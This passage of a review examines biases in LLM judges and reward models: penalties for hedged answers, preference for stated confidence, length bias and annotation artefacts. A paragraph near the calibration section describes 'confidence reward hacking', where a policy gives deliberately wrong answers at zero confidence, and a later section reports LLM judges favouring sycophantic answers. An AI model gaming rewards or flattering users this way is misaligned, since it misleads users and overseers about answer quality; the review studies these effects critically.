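| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they were hedged, and GPT-4o rejected about a quarter. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. Most of the judges caught more wrong answers when those were hedged, but this doesn't mean they became better at finding errors. Llama-3-8B rejected hedged answers more often whether they were right or wrong.

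Strengtheners such as "I am confident that" also serve as a control for answer length, since they add words just as hedges do. They lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct answers by only 1.5 points, compared with 19.0 for hedges.

The researchers also calculated the verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that changed when hedges were added to the correct answers. GPT-4o's rate was 19.8%, with 19.4% of verdicts going from right to wrong and 0.4% from wrong to right. The difference between those two figures is the 19.0-point fall in accuracy. Random variation between runs would cause switches in both directions, so it can't explain such a lopsided result. GPT-4 Turbo switched only 3.2% of its verdicts, mostly from wrong to right.

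Larger judges were generally less affected, but GPT-4o lost far more accuracy than Llama-3-70B. One possible reason is that some of the hedges come close to a refusal. One answer starts with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor, and a judge might treat the opening as a failure to answer. That would still be a mistake, but a different one from penalising caution in general. Separate results for each phrase would help distinguish the two mistakes.

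In EMBER's second test, the judges chose between a correct and a wrong response to an instruction. The researchers used 823 pairs and showed the judges each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct response.

| Judge | Both plain | Correct one hedged, wrong one plain | Correct one hedged, wrong one with strengthener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
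| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

Here even GPT-4 Turbo did worse when the correct response was hedged. Every judge also chose the wrong response slightly less often when it used emphatic wording. The judges therefore favored plain statements most, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones.

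### Do people react the same way?

The researchers gave 100 of the factual questions to nine people, with three judging each version of the answers. The judges were right 87.3% of the time on both the plain answers and those with strengtheners, and 87.0% of the time on the hedged ones. The 0.3-point difference is one verdict out of the 300 given on each version. A sample this small might not reveal a fall of a few points, but it would probably reveal one as large as GPT-4o's.

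EMBER is better evidence of a real error than the tests of emotional tone. The versions of each answer are nearly identical apart from the added phrase, the judge only has to decide whether the answer is correct, and people doing the same task barely react to the hedge.

In a further experiment, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's. A developer relying on this judge would then have picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model. It is less clear here that the judge was wrong, though, because the quality of a response depends on more than correctness, and a hedge can make a response less useful.

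No one seems to have published a rerun of EMBER on judges from 2025 or 2026. Newer judges may do better, but Lukassen and colleagues found no such improvement in their tests of tone.

### Do reward models prefer stated confidence?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models with numeric confidence scores instead of phrases. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and put a score at the end of each answer. They chose the scores at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the scores gave no information about answer quality.

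When two answers were identical except for the confidence score, the reward models consistently chose the one with the higher score. They did this with both preferred and rejected answers, though it may be reasonable only for the preferred ones, since a good answer deserves confidence. When a preferred answer with a low score was paired with a rejected answer with a high score, the models chose the rejected answer much more often than they did without scores.

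RewardBench's rejected answers aren't all false, because some are worse in other ways. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with a known correct answer. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and proposed that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

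Four of their five reward models are recent and rank near the top of RewardBench 2. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa. The questions came from MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers), BigBench (a mixture of tasks) and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K (grade-school mathematics).

The first four result columns show how often each model scored a wrong answer higher when it was hedged. These figures should be high under the proposed order. The last column shows each model's average accuracy loss, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain.

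| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |

The five models lost an average of 22.6 points of accuracy. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking, almost never preferred the hedged version of a wrong mathematics answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B was the only model that usually preferred hedged wrong answers on any of the datasets, and it did so on PlausibleQA. DeBERTa lost the least accuracy, but it may have had less to lose, since it did no better than chance in another of the study's tests on grade-school mathematics.

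Fein and colleagues tested only one hedge, on very short answers. They didn't include a strengthener to control for the extra words or ask people to rank the same answers. Still, the losses are large, and the researchers removed most of the penalty by editing the models' internal representations, which suggests that the models don't need the penalty to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the confidence a reward model prefers matches how well it can answer the question itself. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and noted which label got the highest reward. They then checked whether the model had picked the correct answer when no label was present. The correlation between the preferred label and picking correctly ranged from almost zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where 1 is a perfect match.

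### Is some penalty fair?

A hedge can make a correct answer less useful. A user who reads "I'm not sure, but I think it's 53" has to look the number up or risk it being wrong, but could use "It's 53" right away. A reward model is supposed to measure more than correctness, so it may be reasonable for it to score the unhedged answer higher.

The order that Fein and colleagues propose allows for this, so their finding that reward models nearly always prefer the plain version of a correct answer is not evidence of an error. Neither is Leng and colleagues' result for preferred answers.

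But if usefulness justifies a penalty for hedging a correct answer, it also justifies a bonus for hedging a wrong one. A hedge makes the user more likely to check the answer, which wastes time when the answer is right and prevents a mistake when it is wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) cites research in which expressing confidence in words improved people's judgments of a model's credibility and made people working with AI more accurate. The recent reward models mostly gave a wrong answer a lower score when it was hedged.

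A reward model may fail to reward a hedge on a wrong answer because it has mistakenly scored that answer as correct. Fein and colleagues' results allow an indirect check of this explanation. Fein and colleagues separated the questions where a reward model ranked the plain answers correctly from those where it scored a wrong answer above the correct one. In the second group, the model undervalues the correct answer, so if the explanation is right, it should score a hedge on that answer more favorably.

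On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second, so this preference hardly depended on how it rated the plain answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B behaved more sensibly on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the plain version 84.6% of the time in the first group and 23.5% in the second.

The usefulness argument also doesn't justify preferring an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one. Checking a correct answer is a nuisance, but it is better than trusting a wrong one. On the mathematics questions, the five reward models chose the hedged correct answer only 25% to 47% of the time.

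The argument also doesn't justify the decisions in EMBER's first test. The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the given answer was correct, so its usefulness was irrelevant.

### What would a policy learn from such a reward?

A policy often can't determine whether its answer is right, but it can give the answer with or without a hedge. The table below shows made-up rewards from two scorers. Both subtract 0.3 when a correct answer is hedged. When a wrong answer is hedged, the first adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.3.

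| Answer | Scorer that follows the proposed order | Scorer that always penalises hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct and hedged | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the policy's answer is right. With either scorer, a plain answer earns p on average. With the first scorer, a hedged answer earns an average of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is more than p whenever p is below 0.5, so the policy does best by hedging when its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

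With the second scorer, a hedged answer scores 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3 on average. Hedging lowers the average score by 0.3 no matter how uncertain the policy is, so the policy does best if it never hedges. If its answer has a 20% chance of being right, the plain version scores 0.2 on average and the hedged version scores −0.1.

A scorer that ignored hedges would score an answer the same with or without them, so the policy wouldn't learn when to hedge. It could hedge every answer, and users couldn't tell which ones were uncertain. A judge that only grades correctness should ignore hedges, but a reward meant to teach honesty about uncertainty has to penalise them on correct answers and favour them on wrong ones.

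### Does training make models overconfident?

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after training on people's preferences. Before training, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions. Afterwards, most of their scores were near the top of the scale. One model had learned directly from preference data without a separate reward model, so a biased reward model can't be the whole explanation, and the preferences themselves may favour confidence.

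Other experiments by Leng and colleagues suggest that the reward model does contribute. They retrained reward models to prefer high stated confidence on preferred answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones, then used them to train policies. On grade-school mathematics, this reduced a Llama 3 policy's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary training. Control policies trained with the same prompts asking for confidence but an unmodified reward model were less well calibrated.

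A second method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If m is 1, an answer with r = 2 gets 2.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 at 0.1. An answer with r = 0 gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1.

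This method also improved calibration, but the formula favors extreme statements of confidence. The adjusted reward is linear in s, so a policy does best by stating full confidence when its expected reward is above average, even if it is only slightly more likely than not to be right, and no confidence when its expected reward is below average.

### What does the evidence from 2026 add?

The most direct 2026 experiment on rewarding confident language is inconclusive. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident words. Calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training also gave a small reward for hedging, and Sahoo measured the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options, not the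 confidence it expressed in words.

The evidence that overconfidence persists is clearer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often remain overconfident when wrong. But this doesn't show that reward models cause this overconfidence, because developers often train reasoning models with a program that checks the final answer rather than a reward model.

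A right-or-wrong reward can cause overconfidence without any bias against hedges. As *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out, such a reward doesn't penalise guessing, and training with it often makes calibration worse. The paper adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

Suppose the policy has a 70% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, while claiming certainty gives only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. Stating the true probability always gives the highest expected reward, which is not the case with Leng and colleagues' formula. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training made calibration worse, while this reward improved it.

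Without the first c in the formula, a policy could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success would lose 0.21 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking". It shows that some rewards combining accuracy and calibration also encourage wrong answers, and sets out conditions that prevent this.

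Even a reward that penalises poor calibration may not be enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that models' stated confidence stayed clustered around a few values throughout such training, so the models rarely tried other values and had little chance to learn when to use them. Training the model on examples of calibrated confidence beforehand improved the results of all five methods tested.

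These rewards apply to numbers, but hedges are harder to score because their meaning varies. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence behind each hedge.

For GPT-5, the average from one part of a dataset predicted its confidence in another part with a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to 0.26. "I think" can therefore express quite different levels of confidence in different tasks, and a reward model that gave every "I think" the same bonus or penalty would often be wrong.

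## Do longer answers still win?

A long review has room for more words of praise than a short one, so a method that adds up word scores from a lexicon tends to give it a larger total. Many judges and reward models of 2023 and 2024 also favoured long answers. The results from 2026 conflict. In one large test, length had almost no connection with the verdicts of 21 judges. In another test, some of the same judges favoured padded answers. Several recent reward models score long answers lower even when they are correct.

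### Why did length distort lexicon scores?

In SO-CAL's dictionary, "excellent" is worth +5, "good" +3 and "funny" +2. The table shows the sum and average of these values for three reviews.

| Review | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "An excellent film." | 5 | 5 |
| "An excellent film with a good script." | 8 | 4 |
| "A good cast, good music and a funny dog." | 8 | 2.7 |

The sum puts the third review, which is only mildly favourable, above the first and level with the second. A long enough list of small compliments will outscore any rave review. SO-CAL's discount for repeated words doesn't prevent this, because the compliments can all be different.

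Taboada and colleagues explain that early versions of SO-CAL instead averaged the scores of a review's adjectives. Averaging correctly moves the third review to the bottom, but it also puts the second review below the first, although the second contains the same praise and more. Any compliment weaker than the average so far lowers the score. If neutral adjectives are counted, irrelevant description lowers it too, so "An excellent French film" scores 2.5, half as much as "An excellent film".

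Using an average instead of a sum can't change whether a review is scored positive or negative, because dividing a total by the number of words doesn't change its sign. Developers who only wanted to classify reviews as positive or negative could therefore ignore the problem. It matters to anyone who compares scores, and most uses of judges and reward models involve comparing answers.

Apart from whether short texts score lower, sentiment researchers also asked whether they are easier to classify correctly. Bermingham and Smeaton (2010), in *Classifying sentiment in microblogs*, suggested that posts such as tweets are easier because any sentiment in them is compact and explicit. They got better results on microblogs than on ordinary blogs. Other researchers thought that noise made tweets harder to classify than longer texts, and the question was still open in 2013.

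### What happened in 2023 and 2024?

GPT-4 rarely preferred the padded lists in Zheng and colleagues' test, unlike Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5. But in studies reviewed in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), it tended to choose the longer of two answers of similar quality, and in some tests it preferred long answers that were wrong.

The review describes research from 2023 in which reward models also learned to score longer answers higher, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more helpful. Fein and colleagues list *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, among the papers that documented this bias. In response, some public rankings of chatbots began to adjust for length.

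### What did the test of 21 judges measure?

The best evidence that the problem has faded comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They calculated the correlation between the judge's verdict and the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. A strong positive correlation would mean the longer answer usually wins.

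The largest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and only three of the 21 were above 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models. They don't call the problem solved, because they used one prompt for all the judges and suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

A judge could also penalize longer answers and still show a correlation near zero. These were natural answers, which differed in quality as well as length, and a longer answer is often better because it covers more. Suppose the longer answer deserves to win in 60 pairs out of 100. A perfect judge picks it 60 times, which produces a positive correlation. A judge that picks it 50 times shows no correlation, yet it has wrongly rejected at least ten longer answers. To rule this out, one would need the correlation between length and the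 human votes on the same pairs.

The correlations are also closer to zero than expected from chance alone. With 2,391 pairs, a judge whose verdicts had nothing to do with length could easily show a correlation of 0.02 in either direction, but all 21 correlations are between 0 and about 0.01. The pattern is less odd if the judges mostly agree, since their correlations will then be similar, but the calculation is worth checking. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, so other researchers will be able to check it.

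### Do judges prefer padded answers?

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, took a different approach, with pairs in which length was meant to be the only difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions and an expanded version that added elaboration but no new facts. The average length rose from 64 words to 178. Soumik treats a tie as the right verdict, since the extra words add nothing. The bias score is

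bias = share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer − share where it chose the shorter one

so +1 means that the judge always chose the longer answer and −1 that it always chose the shorter. All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested.

| Judge | Correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Bias on padded pairs (Soumik) | Same pairs, with a prompt to reason step by step |
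|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

Llama 3.3 chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 more. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The other three results are less certain, because with only 50 pairs, a judge with no preference could score anywhere from about −0.28 to +0.28 by luck. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but Claude's score of −0.12 comes from a difference of six pairs.

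The prompt also affected the scores. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.26, and Claude's preference for short answers disappeared. A prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a list of criteria, run in both orders, gave +0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.14 for Claude. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead these judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. These results are a good reason to repeat Norman and colleagues' test with built-in reasoning switched on, although asking a model to reason in the prompt is not the same thing.

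In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. No human judged the pairs, either. Some readers may prefer a 178-word explanation to a 64-word one even if it contains no new facts, so a preference for the longer one isn't necessarily an error.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Soumik originally mixed up an answer's position with its length, which made all five judges appear to prefer short answers. In the corrected figures, three of the five appear to prefer long ones, but the paper's list of main claims still contains the old conclusion.

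### Do the definitions explain the disagreement?

Differences in test design explain part of the gap between Soumik's result and Norman and colleagues'. The MT-Bench answers in Norman and colleagues' test differ in quality as well as length, while the padded pairs in Soumik's differ in little besides length. A judge that used length only to break ties would therefore look much more biased in Soumik's test.

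But even if length only breaks ties, it should have produced a measurable correlation on MT-Bench. Soumik found that people had called 97 of 400 sampled pairs from that benchmark ties, or 24%. If Llama 3.3 favoured the longer answer in those pairs as strongly as it did in the padded ones, and length made no difference in the rest, the correlation would be roughly 0.24 × 0.44, or 0.1. Norman and colleagues found 0.0011. The expected correlation is lower than 0.1, because most natural answers don't differ in length by a factor of nearly three, but it seems unlikely to be a hundred times lower.

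A third experiment suggests that the definitions matter even less. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the time. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, essentially the same statistic Norman and colleagues used, was about +0.25. Two of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, had correlations of only 0.010 and 0.002 in Norman and colleagues' test.

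The type of text may explain the gap. A longer summary can cover more of the article, so length is a fairly good sign of content, while a long chatbot answer may just be wordy. Judges also had to choose a winner when comparing summaries, but could declare a tie on MT-Bench. Either difference could raise the correlation, though neither obviously accounts for a gap this wide.

Zarei and colleagues then made the summaries nearly equal in length. A program counted the words in each summary and had the model rewrite it until it was about a tenth as long as the article. The longer summary now won 57% of the time, and the correlation fell to +0.16. Many verdicts depended instead on the order of the summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the result for 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

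The fall from 74% to 57% shows that length, or something that comes with it, strongly influenced the verdicts. The judges may still have been right, because a model that shortens a summary may also remove facts that made it better. The study included no human graders, so we don't know how often people would have chosen the longer summaries. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also rated longer summaries as better.

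*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images, uses a definition that handles this problem better:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

Length bias can be measured as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is better. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a bias of 20 percentage points. A perfect judge has a bias of zero, however often the longer answer is better. The calculation needs a reliable label for each pair. MT-Bench has human votes, so Norman and colleagues' data would allow it, though the result would depend on whether the voters had a length bias.

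### Do reward models still favour long answers?

Fein and colleagues tested length on the same five reward models they used to study hedging. They started with grade-school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be short or long. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, with similar average lengths of 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times as long, averaging 477 words.

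Each reward model scored all three solutions. The table shows how often it scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
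| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favors longer answers. It usually picks the correct solution when that solution is much longer than the incorrect one, but does no better than chance when the two are similar in length. If it were tested only on pairs where the correct solution is much longer, it would appear to be the best of the five at mathematics.

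The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that this went too far. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranks a correct solution over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution is concise, but only 56% of the time when it is verbose.

As with hedges, some penalty for length is fair, since a reader who wants the answer to a school problem would rather read 171 words than 477. Fein and colleagues object only because the penalty is large enough to rank a wrong solution first.

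Length may also be a useful warning sign when a scorer can't tell whether an answer is right. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes research in which verbose answers were often less accurate than concise ones, and verbosity was associated with signs of uncertainty in the model. A reward model that learned this pattern would do well on average but fail here, because the long solution is always the correct one.

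The test has two gaps. First, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions and could have introduced errors or confusing steps, which would justify part of the lower score. However, the researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models by removing a length-related signal from their internal representations, which suggests that errors in the text weren't the main cause. Second, the test included no long incorrect solutions, so it couldn't show whether DeBERTa usually prefers a long wrong solution to a short right one, as we would expect if it rewards length regardless of correctness.

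In the same study, rewards rose with length on RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request. The correlation was 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.611 for DeBERTa. These figures don't necessarily contradict the finding that newer reward models give longer answers lower rewards, because they combine answers to different prompts. A request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and rewards can't be compared across prompts.

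To avoid this problem, Fein and colleagues also had the reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, and measured the correlation between length and reward within each prompt. Ignoring sign, it averaged 0.10 across the five models. The link is therefore much weaker among answers to the same prompt than the combined figures suggest. Developers compare answers this way when they use a reward model to pick the best one.

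### When do extra words deserve credit?

An answer can get longer by becoming more complete or by saying the same thing again. Here are three answers to "Is 91 a prime number?":

- "No, it isn't."
- "No, it isn't, because 91 is 7 times 13."
- "No, it isn't, so 91 is not a prime."

The second and third answers each add six words to the first. The second gives a reason the user can check, and the third only repeats itself. A judge grading helpfulness should prefer the second, while a judge grading only correctness should treat all three alike. Any measure based on word counts cannot distinguish the second from the third.

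Soumik tried to separate the two kinds of length by adding 25 pairs in which the longer answer was more complete. Each pair contained a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut off about 40% of the way through. With the plain prompt, the five judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of cases.

A judge that preferred long answers regardless of content would also choose the full ones, so this result means little without the padded pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer in all 25 pairs with a full answer but in at most 70% of the padded pairs, although the longer answer was nearly three times as long as the shorter one in both sets. Its verdicts therefore seem to depend on missing content as well as length. A stricter test would extend the same short answer once with padding and once with the missing content, adding the same number of words each time, as in the example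 of 91.

Some of what looked like length bias in older judges may have been a preference for answers with more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes research from 2024 that split an answer's win rate into its desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information in it, which does. Longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. A high win rate for long answers is therefore poor evidence of bias on its own, though extra information can't explain the results of Zheng and colleagues' test, where the padded lists contained nothing new.

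Extra information can also mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested judges on pairs of answers in which the more informative answer was the wrong choice 32% of the time, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. These results are close to the 68% and 50% that a judge would have scored by always picking the more informative answer without looking at the image.

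Rubrics limit the reward for padding because an answer gets credit for each criterion only once. But a long answer can still gain points by covering everything the rubric might mention. Under HealthBench's scoring, extra material lowers the score only if it matches a criterion that describes a fault. If a user needs one sentence and the rubric lists ten desirable details, an answer that includes all ten will get the top score, even if the user has to search for the sentence they need.

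## Why do the same errors return?

Judges and reward models don't look words up in a lexicon, so when they repeat a lexicon's mistakes, there must be another reason. There are four main possibilities:

- Human raters like the feature, and the reward model learns their taste.
- The feature happens to be common in good answers, and the reward model learns to use it as a shortcut.
- The model already had the preference before anyone trained it to score answers.
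- The model doesn't understand the language well enough to judge correctly.

Each of these explanations has some evidence. Raters' tastes and shortcuts in the data explain several of the best-studied cases, while a lack of understanding is a plausible cause mainly of errors on sarcasm and negation. Whatever the cause, the errors can do more harm than they did in sentiment analysis, because a policy trained against a scorer can learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates.

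### Do raters like jargon, or do good answers just contain more of it?

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues found a flaw in a widely used dataset of sentence pairs. Crowd workers had read one sentence and written three others: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that couldn't be. A simple classifier that saw only the workers' sentences labelled about 67% of them correctly, twice as many as guessing would. Workers had often written the impossible sentence by adding a word such as "nobody", so the classifier could learn to associate negation with contradiction. Researchers call such accidental clues annotation artefacts.

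Preference data may contain similar clues. Suppose experts write more accurate answers than other people and also use more jargon. Raters who care only about accuracy will then tend to choose answers with jargon, and a reward model may learn to reward the jargon. It would learn the same thing if the jargon itself impressed the raters. Researchers can tell these cases apart with minimal pairs, which here are two answers that differ only in jargon. If raters still prefer the version with jargon, they like it for its own sake.

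Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people voted on each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

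The researchers gave the same pairs to three LLM judges and four reward models. The reward models had all learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork. On average they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the five features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

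The reward models' preference for lists seems to reflect people's actual taste. People liked lists in both the rewritten pairs and the training data, and the models chose them about as often as people did. The models' preference for jargon looks more like a shortcut. Raters had chosen jargon slightly more often than not in the training data, but people liked it less when nothing else differed, and the models still favoured it.

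Vagueness is harder to explain. The reward models favored vague answers much more than people did, even though vagueness had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models roughly matched people, but the LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The companies behind these judges don't publish their preference data, so outsiders can't check whether it explains the difference.

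Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with winning the comparison at an average of +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models therefore clearly favored features that people, on the whole, slightly disliked.

These correlations don't show how large a bonus the reward models give. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.18. But a reward model always ranks the higher-scoring answer first, however small the difference. Suppose two versions of an answer are nearly identical, and differences other than jargon shift the reward gap between them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. A jargon bonus of 0.18 would make the version with jargon win about 96% of the time. The same bonus would rarely change the ranking of two answers that clearly differ in quality.

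Bharadwaj and colleagues weakened the reward models' preferences for jargon and vagueness by retraining the models on examples in which answers with either trait lose. This fits the idea that the original training data caused the preferences, although new data might also override a preference that came from somewhere else.

### Raters who took a shortcut

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives a clearer example of raters passing on their habits. OpenAI researchers used 60,000 human choices to train one language model to summarise news articles and another to summarise Reddit posts. Both models mostly copied from the source, and the news model lifted whole sentences 98% of the time.

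For news, raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 84% to 16%. They even preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary, by 89% to 11%. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the news summaries themselves and found 29 accurate, compared with 20 from a model that copied less.

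Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying because this let them work quickly. If so, the reward model accurately predicted the raters' choices, but those choices didn't reflect what the researchers meant by a good summary.

### What do reward models memorise?

A reward model can also learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions to it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this on two datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model 25 times on different parts of the data, so that each pair of answers was in 20 of the training sets and missing from the other five. They then calculated

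memorisation = probability of the person's choice when the pair was in training − probability when it wasn't

If the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.3 when trained without it, the score is the difference, 0.6. The model gets this pair right only because it was trained on it.

The researchers labelled every answer for 84 features and looked for those that were associated with memorisation. The reward models usually judged new pairs correctly when the person had preferred the longer and more complex answer, or the one that complied with the request. When the person had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models did much better on pairs they had already seen. In effect, they had learned the rule that longer and more compliant answers are better and memorised exceptions to it, so they still apply the rule to new questions.

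The models also picked up artefacts of how researchers had collected the data. In one dataset, the answers came from 21 chatbots. Apart from how strongly the person preferred the chosen answer, the strongest influence on the reward models' performance was which chatbots had written the two answers. A chatbot's style can predict which answer people prefer without being the reason they prefer it, much as the word "nobody" predicted a contradiction.

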